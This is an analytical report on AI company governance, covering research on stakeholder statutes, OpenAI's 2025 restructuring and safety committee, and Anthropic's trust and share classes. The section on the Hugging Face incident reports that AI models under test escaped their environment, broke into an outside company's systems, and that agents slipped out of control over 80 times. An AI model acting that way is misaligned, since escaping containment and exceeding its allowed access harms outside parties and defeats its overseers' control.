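Other researchers have used the statutes to study companies that were not up for sale. *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* (Flammer and Kacperczyk, 2016) compared changes in patenting at companies whose state adopted a statute with changes at companies elsewhere. The companies under the statutes produced more patents, and later patents cited each of those patents at least 6.3% more often, according to MIT News. Researchers use citations as a rough measure of an invention's importance. Kacperczyk's explanation is that people attempt breakthroughs more readily when they feel secure, because breakthroughs take time and can put careers at risk.

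In *Stakeholder Orientation and Firm Value*, Cremers, Guernsey and Sepe (2019) looked at what happened to stockholders, using 101,989 annual observations of industrial companies from 1983 to 2015. They measured value by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. A statute raised Tobin's Q by 0.072, or 3.8% of the average of 1.92. For a company with $1 billion of assets in its accounts, that is an extra $72 million of market value.

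The gain was larger at companies that depend heavily on others, such as those with many workers, one very large customer or a strategic partner. Cremers and colleagues suggest that employees and suppliers invest more in their relationship with a company if they expect directors to protect them after a takeover. In an earlier version of the paper, Sepe, Guernsey and Cremers (2018) also reported that the statutes improved job security, but that the benefits were offset at companies where managers were more likely to act in their own interest.

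Studies of other outcomes point in several directions:

- Lu and Wei (2024), in *Stakeholder orientation and product market performance*, found that sales growth rose by 1.7% relative to companies in other states.
- Gao, Li and Ma (2017), in *Stakeholder Orientation and the Cost of Debt*, found that companies could borrow more cheaply. They studied lenders mainly because loan terms are well recorded, while effects on employees, customers and suppliers are harder to measure.
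- According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Stakeholder Orientation Affects Labor Investment Efficiency* (2024), companies became worse at matching their hiring to their economic needs. This happened most at companies in danger of a takeover, where managers had more reason to win employees over to protect their own jobs.

The last result suggests that managers did sometimes favour employees, but partly for their own benefit. Managers who want to keep their jobs need allies against a hostile buyer, but they no longer need them once they have agreed to sell.

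### Can researchers trust these comparisons?

Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, explain why state takeover laws can mislead researchers. The first problem is that 43 states passed at least 153 of these laws from 1982 onwards, and constituency statutes were only one of five main types. If a state adopted a constituency statute in the same year as a law strengthening poison pills, and patents then rose, a researcher who looked only at the constituency statute would credit it with an increase that the poison pill law might have caused.

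Many companies also had their own takeover defences, so a new law changed little for them. Some had lobbied for the law, so it was not an outside event for them. Before 1982, when a Supreme Court decision effectively struck them down, 38 states had strong takeover laws, so a study is wrong to treat the 1970s as a period without protection.

Karpoff and Wittry reworked nine earlier studies to account for these problems, and the conclusions changed substantially. Most of the studies concerned business combination laws, which restrict deals between a company and a hostile buyer, not constituency statutes. One had found that business combination laws reduced patenting. With the new controls, that effect remained only among the few companies that had lobbied for the laws.

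The same criticism applies in part to the research on constituency statutes. Cremers and colleagues say that Flammer and Kacperczyk did not control for the other takeover laws. Cremers and colleagues did control for them, and started their data in 1983 to avoid the older laws. Their estimate stayed between 0.059 and 0.083 whichever state they left out, so no single state explains it. But the controls in their main estimate do not include companies' own takeover defences.

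Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, applied newer statistical methods to takeover laws and found little evidence of any consistent effect on companies. Baker argues that the laws added little because boards could already block a hostile buyer with a poison pill. That explanation fits less well for the 26 of 35 constituency statutes that cover all of a board's decisions, not just takeovers.

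The evidence from sale contracts is stronger than the evidence on patents and value because it comes from reading what directors agreed to, not from a statistical model. Still, the two sets of results are compatible. If secure employees invent more, a board that treats them well also makes money for stockholders, and may do so without caring about employees for their own sake. When a company is sold for cash, its stockholders leave, and any later gain from treating employees well goes to the buyer. Directors almost never protected employees in such sales, where doing so would only cost the old stockholders money.

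A higher share price is therefore weak evidence that a duty to consider others makes directors sacrifice profit. In the example of the delayed AI model, waiting costs stockholders $4 billion and spares outsiders an expected $10 billion, so the board faces a choice like the one in the sales. One difference is that an AI company's directors usually stay on after a release and have to live with its effects on their reputation.

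### Why directors have little reason to help outsiders

Bebchuk and colleagues tested several explanations for what they found in the contracts. One was that directors doubted the law let them put others ahead of stockholders. The results were similar in the 37 deals where the company came from one of four states whose statutes expressly reject any priority for stockholders. Another was that directors feared a court would copy Delaware's *Revlon* doctrine and require them to get the best price. Of the 58 deals in states whose courts had refused to follow *Revlon*, 95% put no limit on firing.

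Directors might also have worried that stockholders would vote down a lower price, so Bebchuk and colleagues looked at 30 deals where the price was more than 25% above the market and holders of over 70% of all shares had voted in favour. These boards could probably have given up some of the price to protect employees. Only two obtained anything notable. One buyer agreed to keep 25 named employees, and another agreed to keep the headquarters in place for a year if that was commercially reasonable. Newer attitudes had not made much difference by 2017 to 2019 either, although business leaders were then talking a great deal about serving all stakeholders.

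Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that directors have good incentives to serve stockholders and themselves, and hardly any to help others beyond the point where doing so benefits stockholders or directors. Stockholders elect directors and can replace them, and companies pay directors and executives partly in shares.

Suppose an executive in the AI model example owns 0.1% of the company, and delay reduces the company's value by the full $4 billion of lost profit. The executive loses $4 million. The executive receives none of the $10 billion that outsiders gain, though the delay might bring a better reputation or a clearer conscience. A law that permits the executive to consider outsiders doesn't change the executive's financial loss or give the executive a share of the outsiders' gain.

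Bebchuk and Tallarita also argue that giving directors more discretion can do harm. Directors may use concern for others as an excuse to resist stockholders who want to replace them, and the public may press less hard for laws that would protect people directly. The contracts show that directors did little for outsiders, but it would take separate evidence to show that the statutes reduced the pressure for regulation.

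### Do directors follow the law or their own values?

The usual reply to the argument from incentives is that some directors want to do the right thing but may hold back for fear of a lawsuit. A law that removes that fear could change their decisions.

Jacob Rose's experiment in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (2007) offers some evidence that legal duties affect directors' decisions. Rose gave experienced American directors business decisions in which the profitable option was legal but harmed others. The directors recognised the ethical problem but sometimes chose profit, explaining that they believed the law required them to maximise stockholder value. Rose concluded that teaching directors more ethics would change little. If the directors gave their real reasons, changing the law might achieve more.

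However, people may blame the law for a choice they would have made anyway. The business judgment rule already gave these directors more freedom than they thought they had, so better legal advice might have helped as much as a new statute. The experiment also used hypothetical decisions, so no director's money or job was at stake.

Renée Adams, Amir Licht and Lilach Sagiv found a larger role for personal values. In *Shareholders and Stakeholders* (2011), they surveyed the directors and chief executives of Sweden's listed companies, using short dilemmas based on well-known court cases. Those who placed more value on achievement, power and independence tended to side with shareholders, while those who cared more about the welfare of all people and of nature tended to side with other stakeholders. Directors chosen by employees were also less inclined to favour shareholders.

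Licht and Adams later put similar questions to more than 900 directors from many countries. Directors' answers again correlated with their personal values, but not with the strength of their country's legal protection for shareholders or employees. Countries differ in many ways besides law, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of legal duties, but it is evidence against the idea that directors simply do what the law requires.

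These findings can be reconciled with Rose's. Directors who think the law requires them to pursue profit may set their personal values aside, while those who think it allows a choice will rely on them. If so, a duty to consider the mission mostly lets directors act on the values they already have, and who chooses the directors matters more than how the duty is worded.

### Has a compulsory duty worked better in Britain?

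Since 2007, section 172 of the Companies Act has required British directors to consider employees, the community and the environment, so it might show whether requiring directors to consider others works better than permitting it. Official reviews have produced little evidence either way. In 2017 the House of Commons business committee recommended fuller reporting on how directors carry out the duty, and wanted a regulator to be able to take them to court over it as a last resort. Since 2019 large companies have had to publish a yearly statement explaining how their directors considered the matters listed in section 172.

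The statements are companies' own accounts of their decisions, and they don't show what the directors would have decided without the duty. There is also no obvious comparison group, because the duty began at the same time for every company in the country.

Bebchuk and colleagues expect very little from the British approach. They argue that if directors may help others only when this is good for shareholders, others should get no more than they would from a board that openly pursued shareholder value. Supporters hope that reminding directors to consider others will at least make them notice when treating others well would also benefit shareholders.

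### How far does this evidence apply to PBCs?

A PBC's directors must balance other people's interests, whereas the constituency statutes only permit directors to consider them. Because the duty is compulsory, directors should at least discuss those interests, which could help where they would otherwise have overlooked a danger. The duty does much less to change directors' incentives, because stockholders still elect the directors of a typical PBC and only stockholders can sue them over the duty.

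Connecticut's constituency statute said that directors "shall" consider other groups until 2010, when the state changed the word to "may". Only two of the 110 sales that Bebchuk and colleagues studied involved Connecticut companies, far too few for a direct test of whether the duty changed directors' decisions.

A stronger reason to expect more of PBCs is that companies choose to become them, whereas the statutes covered companies whose directors and investors had mostly shown no interest in a mission. A PBC's founders may pick directors who share its purpose, and its investors know about that purpose when they buy shares. Legal protection is more useful to such a board than to the boards in the study. But the difference would come partly from the people involved, and it could fade as founders leave and new investors elect new directors.

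A PBC's specific benefit also gives directors something definite to ask a buyer to protect. Researchers could test whether directors do so by using Bebchuk and colleagues' method and reading the contracts for PBC sales. They would check whether the buyer had to keep the mission, for how long, and who could enforce the promise.

The argument from incentives is weakest when someone other than investors chooses the directors, as OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can. These directors need not fear that investors will vote them out for an unprofitable decision, but they may still own shares, and their company still has to raise money.

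## What did OpenAI's 2025 conversion change?

A nonprofit, not the investors, appoints the directors who run OpenAI's business. Until October 2025, those directors had a legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Since OpenAI turned its business into a PBC, they have had that duty only on safety and security issues. On everything else, they must balance the mission against other interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made written commitments that go well beyond what the law requires of a PBC.

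### How the nonprofit controlled the business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI it meant AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. A nonprofit can't sell shares, and OpenAI wanted far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary.

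By 2025 the subsidiary was a limited liability company, a form whose owners can write almost any rule into its operating agreement. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the conversion, points out that OpenAI's agreement gave directors a primary duty to advance the charitable mission. OpenAI capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern AGI itself.

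The nonprofit did little besides holding these powers. After the for-profit subsidiary was created, the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least that month. If so, the conversion took less power from the nonprofit in practice than the legal changes suggest. But the old duty still mattered, because an attorney general could have sued to enforce it.

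### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI. According to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted into a more traditional business without profit caps. That December OpenAI proposed that a PBC run the business while the nonprofit funded charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept some shares but lost control.

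Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, and OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to benefit everyone. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the finances. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged both to step in, arguing that the nonprofit's founding certificate did not allow it to give up control.

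On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a petition from nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

Not For Private Gain replied that control was not enough, because a standard PBC's directors would still be free to favour profit. The coalition wanted OpenAI to write the old duty into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general later obtained this only for safety and security issues.

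The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the mission comes before profit | All decisions | None | Safety and security issues |
| Who appoints the business's directors | The nonprofit | Stockholders | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation |
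| What the attorneys general can oversee | The nonprofit's control of the whole business | Almost nothing in the business | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the agreements |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The PBC | The PBC, subject to the Foundation's safety powers |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | A reported $30 billion | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

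The change in the last row leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does fairly well and worse off if it becomes enormously profitable. Suppose the old caps had allowed investors a total of $500 billion (an invented figure, since OpenAI has not disclosed the real one). If OpenAI eventually paid out $400 billion, investors would have received nearly all of it under the old rules, while the nonprofit's 26% share would now give it $104 billion. If OpenAI paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $1.5 trillion under the old rules but would now get $520 billion.

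The warrant could narrow that gap. It gives the Foundation extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, though OpenAI has not said how many. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this target gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when it should be reviewing models for safety.

### What the restructuring agreements require

OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General's Office (2025) on 27 October. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarizes nearly the same terms for Delaware. Apart from the safety clauses, the main commitments concern control, the mission and reporting.

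The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation keeps its powers as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up.

The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated public benefit, to sell the company or its material assets, or to create most kinds of new stock that can vote for directors. At an ordinary PBC, the board and a majority of the stockholders could do all of this. A deal like Inflection's, in which a rival licenses the models and hires the staff, might not need the Foundation's approval if the licence does not count as a sale.

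The Foundation must notify California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not give him a veto, so he would have to go to court to stop the change.

**Mission.** The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation and must publish the OpenAI Charter as its principles for carrying out that mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain values this promise but notes that it is not in the PBC's certificate, where it would be legally binding.

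Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts took this as a signal that profit now came before safety. The edit did not change the directors' legal duty, which depends on the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The memorandum left the mission in that certificate unchanged, and Delaware's description of that mission still includes the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

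**Reports and meetings.** The PBC must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission. Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. Senior managers must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and some of the Foundation's directors must be available to do so twice a year.

The memorandum does not list what the yearly report must contain. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) listed eight things the report should cover, including how the company interprets its safety duty and what staff it has given the SSC.

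If OpenAI breaks these terms, Bonta can take the company to San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. Members of the public can't sue under it, so its effect depends on how willing the attorneys general are to enforce it.

### A duty to prioritise inside a duty to balance

In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta announced that the concessions he had secured would ensure "safety will be prioritized". He was relying on paragraph 8 of the memorandum, which requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". OpenAI put this rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, which can limit the board's powers under Delaware law.

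On any other subject, such as the price of a ChatGPT subscription, OpenAI's directors have the same balancing duty as the directors of any other PBC.

In the example of the delayed model, an ordinary PBC's board could lawfully release the model or delay it. If the release is a safety issue, OpenAI's board must ignore the $4 billion of lost profit and consider only the expected $10 billion of harm to outsiders, so only delay serves the mission.

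Under the clause, board minutes recording a discussion of the lost $4 billion would be evidence that OpenAI's directors had broken the rule, whereas at an ordinary PBC the same minutes would show directors doing their job. A plaintiff would find such a breach easier to prove than a failure to balance, although no court has yet interpreted the clause. The student-loan company in the MPower case had no such rule in its certificate.

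Directors could still find lawful reasons to release the model, such as the medical benefits that patients would lose by waiting. They might also argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pay for research that benefits everyone. The clause does not clearly forbid them from treating money as a means to the mission rather than as a benefit to stockholders.

The Foundation faces a similar temptation. It owned 26% of the PBC at the conversion, so its share of the lost $4 billion would be $1.04 billion, which it could otherwise give to medical research. Its directors must put the mission first in everything they do, but they could sincerely believe that the grants would do more good than the delay.

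### What counts as a safety issue?

The agreements do not define "safety and security issues", but the term includes every decision that SSC members make in that role, so the stricter duty applies to whatever reaches the committee.

Whether to release a model that can help people attack computer networks is clearly a safety issue, but most of OpenAI's important decisions are harder to classify. Suppose it has $1 billion worth of spare computing power and could use it either to monitor its own experiments or to serve more customers. If this is a safety issue, the directors must ignore the income from those customers. If it is an ordinary budget decision, they can balance the income against the risk, and Delaware's safe harbour protects them. The agreements do not settle who classifies the decision.

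If safety is read broadly, nearly every decision to train a more powerful model is a safety issue, and OpenAI's directors have almost the same duty as before 2025. If it is read narrowly, the duty covers little more than a final check before release. The memorandum gives some support to the broad reading, because the SSC oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". Not For Private Gain accepts that lobbying is not explicitly covered, even though profits and mission can easily conflict when legislators are writing safety rules.

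Two documents could clear up some of this. One is a September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the SSC's authority. The other is a contract between the PBC and the Foundation that is supposed to give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety-related actions. OpenAI must send the contract to Bonta, but it had made neither document public by September 2026. Not For Private Gain therefore could not tell whether the committee had any say over decisions such as OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

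### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors is only useful if the Foundation's board can judge the PBC independently. By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors were also directors of the PBC, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal. When the Foundation's board considers whether to replace the PBC's directors, those nine are deciding about themselves and their colleagues.

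These nine directors must put the mission first in Foundation meetings, but in PBC meetings they must balance it against stockholders' interests unless the subject is safety. The agreements require yearly training on how to keep the two duties separate. Training can help a director who is confused about which duty applies, but it won't do much about one who has come to see a problem as the company does.

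Two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. Under the agreements, the SSC's chair can't be a PBC director but may attend all PBC board meetings and must receive the same information as PBC directors. Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026.

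The agreements gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who did not also serve the PBC, and Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before that deadline. The California text refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but even the critics' *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

The Foundation could have met the requirement with somebody much less critical than Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wanted AI companies to stop their work on algorithms "right now". Christiano has one vote on the SSC,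 and whether the committee could order OpenAI to stop such research depends on unpublished documents.

The agreements also require most of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning not managers and with no interest that could compromise their judgement. The PBC's board itself decides who meets this test. Altman is the only manager on the board, so OpenAI can reasonably say it complies. Critics reply that many of the other directors do business with the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is an OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

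A director whose own business relies on OpenAI has a further reason to want it to grow. Such ties matter because the duty depends on directors ignoring the company's financial interests, but the ties don't show that anyone made a bad decision about safety.

### How often has the committee said no?

The SSC can require OpenAI to take safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The best evidence that it uses this power comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit.

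The attorneys general's deal did not end the lawsuit by Musk, a co-founder and early donor, over OpenAI's charitable mission, because the memorandum leaves other litigation unaffected. Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the deal "hastily arranged" and promised to fight on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The case went to trial in a federal court in California in spring 2026. It did not undo the conversion, and OpenAI's business was still a PBC under the Foundation in November 2026.

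Kolter testified on 12 May that the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. This is better evidence than most PBCs could offer, because a body with no duty to stockholders made the company wait.

But the published accounts of this testimony don't give dates, reasons or lengths for the delays. The SSC already had its powers before the conversion, so some or all of the delays may have happened before it, and the agreements can't have caused those. It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up by delaying, since waiting two weeks for another round of tests is much easier to accept than shelving a profitable model.

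Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of labour differently at the same trial, testifying that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about who employs safety researchers, and a committee can oversee safety without running a laboratory. Still, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help with oversight, although it had hired several people to make grants. The SSC's members are part-time directors, so without their own staff they depend largely on what the company tells them.

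### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident tested whether the restructuring agreements apply to decisions OpenAI makes long before it releases a model.

Not For Private Gain lists several such decisions. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests on 7 July. After the break-in, the company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

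These are safety decisions on any sensible reading, but the agreements have limited effect here. The duty to consider only the mission binds the PBC's directors and the members of the SSC, and it does not affect decisions that employees make without consulting them. Employees made these decisions, and there is no public evidence that the directors or the SSC knew about the warnings.

The SSC's clearest power, halting a release, was also no use, because OpenAI had not released these models or decided to. But the committee's authority over "processes and practices" in development is wide enough to cover testing. It could, for instance, have required OpenAI to report every escape to the committee, or to stop tests until the committee had approved a fix. It may have had such a rule, but OpenAI has not described the committee's role in the events before the break-in.

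OpenAI also had not updated its internal procedures to fit the new structure. It uses its Preparedness Framework, which dated from April 2025, to decide whether a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain points out that in September 2026 the framework still did not reflect the two separate entities or the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI had by then promised to update it.

Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI is "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause. That wording seems fair, given how little outsiders know. Staff could have continued the tests because they underestimated the danger, and that mistake would not breach a rule about which interests directors may weigh. There is a stronger case that oversight was weak, because nobody has produced evidence that the SSC was following events before they became public.

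OpenAI has since put the SSC in charge of overseeing its investigation. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. This could give the SSC better information than it gets from managers. But the assessments are voluntary, so OpenAI could end them without breaking the restructuring agreements.

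### California goes to court

On the same day, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and testing dangerous models without enough supervision. It blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

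If that is accurate, it describes what the mission-only clause was supposed to prevent. But Bonta sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to companies of every kind, including ordinary corporations. These claims also don't require him to prove what OpenAI's directors were thinking about when they made a decision.

The complaint also suggests that the memorandum has not kept Bonta well informed. OpenAI must give his office "timely information" about its operations before their regular meetings. Yet Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and complains that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California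 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The financial penalties could be very small for OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, though the court might count violations quite differently. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profit from the alleged violations, and wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates. Such an order could constrain OpenAI more than the balancing duty does.

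OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, has published detailed technical and independent reports, and has strengthened its safeguards. He is right that other companies' models have broken into outside systems during tests. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI is unusually careless, but it doesn't support the argument that its unusual structure makes it safer.

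### What going public would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing would not automatically cancel the Foundation's rights. The Foundation's power to appoint directors and the mission-only clause are in the PBC's certificate, and the SSC's approval right is in a contract.

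The risk is that the Foundation agrees to weaken these rights. Companies often rewrite their certificates of incorporation before going public, and banks or large investors might prefer a simpler structure. The Foundation could refuse, but nine of its eleven directors would also be directors of the company selling the shares. Bonta's office would get 21 days' notice of any change to the mission or to the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The coalition Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm in advance that all these rights will survive. According to the Economic Security Project, another coalition has asked Bonta to review the Foundation's governance and obtain an independent valuation of its assets before an offering.

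Even with the rights intact, selling new shares would make it slightly easier for investors to remove directors, which requires the votes of two-thirds of all shares. If every common share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other stockholders must supply all of those votes. They held 74% of the shares at the conversion, so holders of about 90% of that stock had to agree. If OpenAI then sold new shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%, and holders of 87% of the remaining stock would be enough. Microsoft, which held about 27% at the conversion, could still block a removal by siding with the Foundation. Even if investors removed directors, the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

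A listing would also help people who want to hold OpenAI to its mission. A prospectus would have to describe the Foundation's special rights, and the minimum holding needed to sue over the balancing duty would fall to $2 million of shares. It is less clear whether that minimum applies to a suit over the mission-only clause, because the Delaware statute refers only to the duty to balance.

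## Who decides what Anthropic's mission requires?

Anthropic's directors must balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and its public benefit. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic relies more on changing who chooses the directors than on changing their duty. A trust with no financial stake in the company elects some of the directors. Since the listing in November 2026, the seven founders have had a majority of the votes on most other matters.

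In explaining its reasons for the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that the PBC form lets directors weigh the public's interests but "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders". Like Bebchuk and Tallarita, it thought that directors' incentives push a board towards profit, even if the law permits other aims.

Anthropic considered this a bigger problem in AI than in most industries because of externalities, the costs and benefits a business creates for people who have no dealings with it. Customers who dislike Claude can stop paying for it, but members of the public who might be hurt in an AI disaster have no contract with the company that they could use to influence it. Anthropic therefore wanted most of its directors to answer to somebody who would consider the public's interests.

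### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five seats for trustees, who own no Anthropic stock. It is a purpose trust, which means the trustees run it for a stated aim rather than for the benefit of named people. Its aim is the same as the company's.

The trust owns the only share of Class T stock, which has no financial value but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

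The trustees also advise the board and management on the benefits and risks of AI, according to Anthropic. The company must tell them in advance about certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by an analyst writing as loops (2026), gives two examples from the certificate of incorporation: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the shares. This notice gives the trust time to act through its directors, but not a veto. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

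Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three others in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Shah was the only original trustee left. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

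The trust's trustees must make sure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects, but the trust does not require the company to prioritise any of these. In the delayed-model example, the trustees could support either choice. But they would lose none of the $4 billion, so they have less reason than most people at the company to prefer a release.

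### How stockholders could end the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. Most changes need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other stockholders. However, "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic designed the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience with the arrangement and the stakes would be higher.

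Anthropic's announcement gave no percentages. loops looked for the failsafe provision in the certificate and found only a mechanism for converting Class T stock into ordinary stock, which requires the trust's own consent. The failsafe is therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which was not public on 7 October 2026. The trust also appears to have signed a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom it can appoint, and that was not public either.

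The percentage of votes needed to end the trust matters a great deal. Suppose the founders' 50.1% counted towards the total. At 67%, they would need about a third of the remaining votes. At 95%, they would need about nine-tenths, so stockholders with just over 5% of all votes could prevent the trust from ending.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the October registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the founders need the employees' support but not any outside investor's. The employees could refuse, because many of them joined for the mission, but those who own stock also stand to gain from a quick release.

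### The founders' majority

Anthropic filed the registration statement on 26 October. The company has five classes of stock and separates voting rights from the right to a share of the profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's charitable fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
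| F | The founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes certain directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders hold the single Class F share through a company called the Founder LLC. Its first members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share keeps 50.1% of the vote no matter how much stock Anthropic sells. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally can't affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg).

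Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Together the seven owned roughly 9% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave them with less than 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes.

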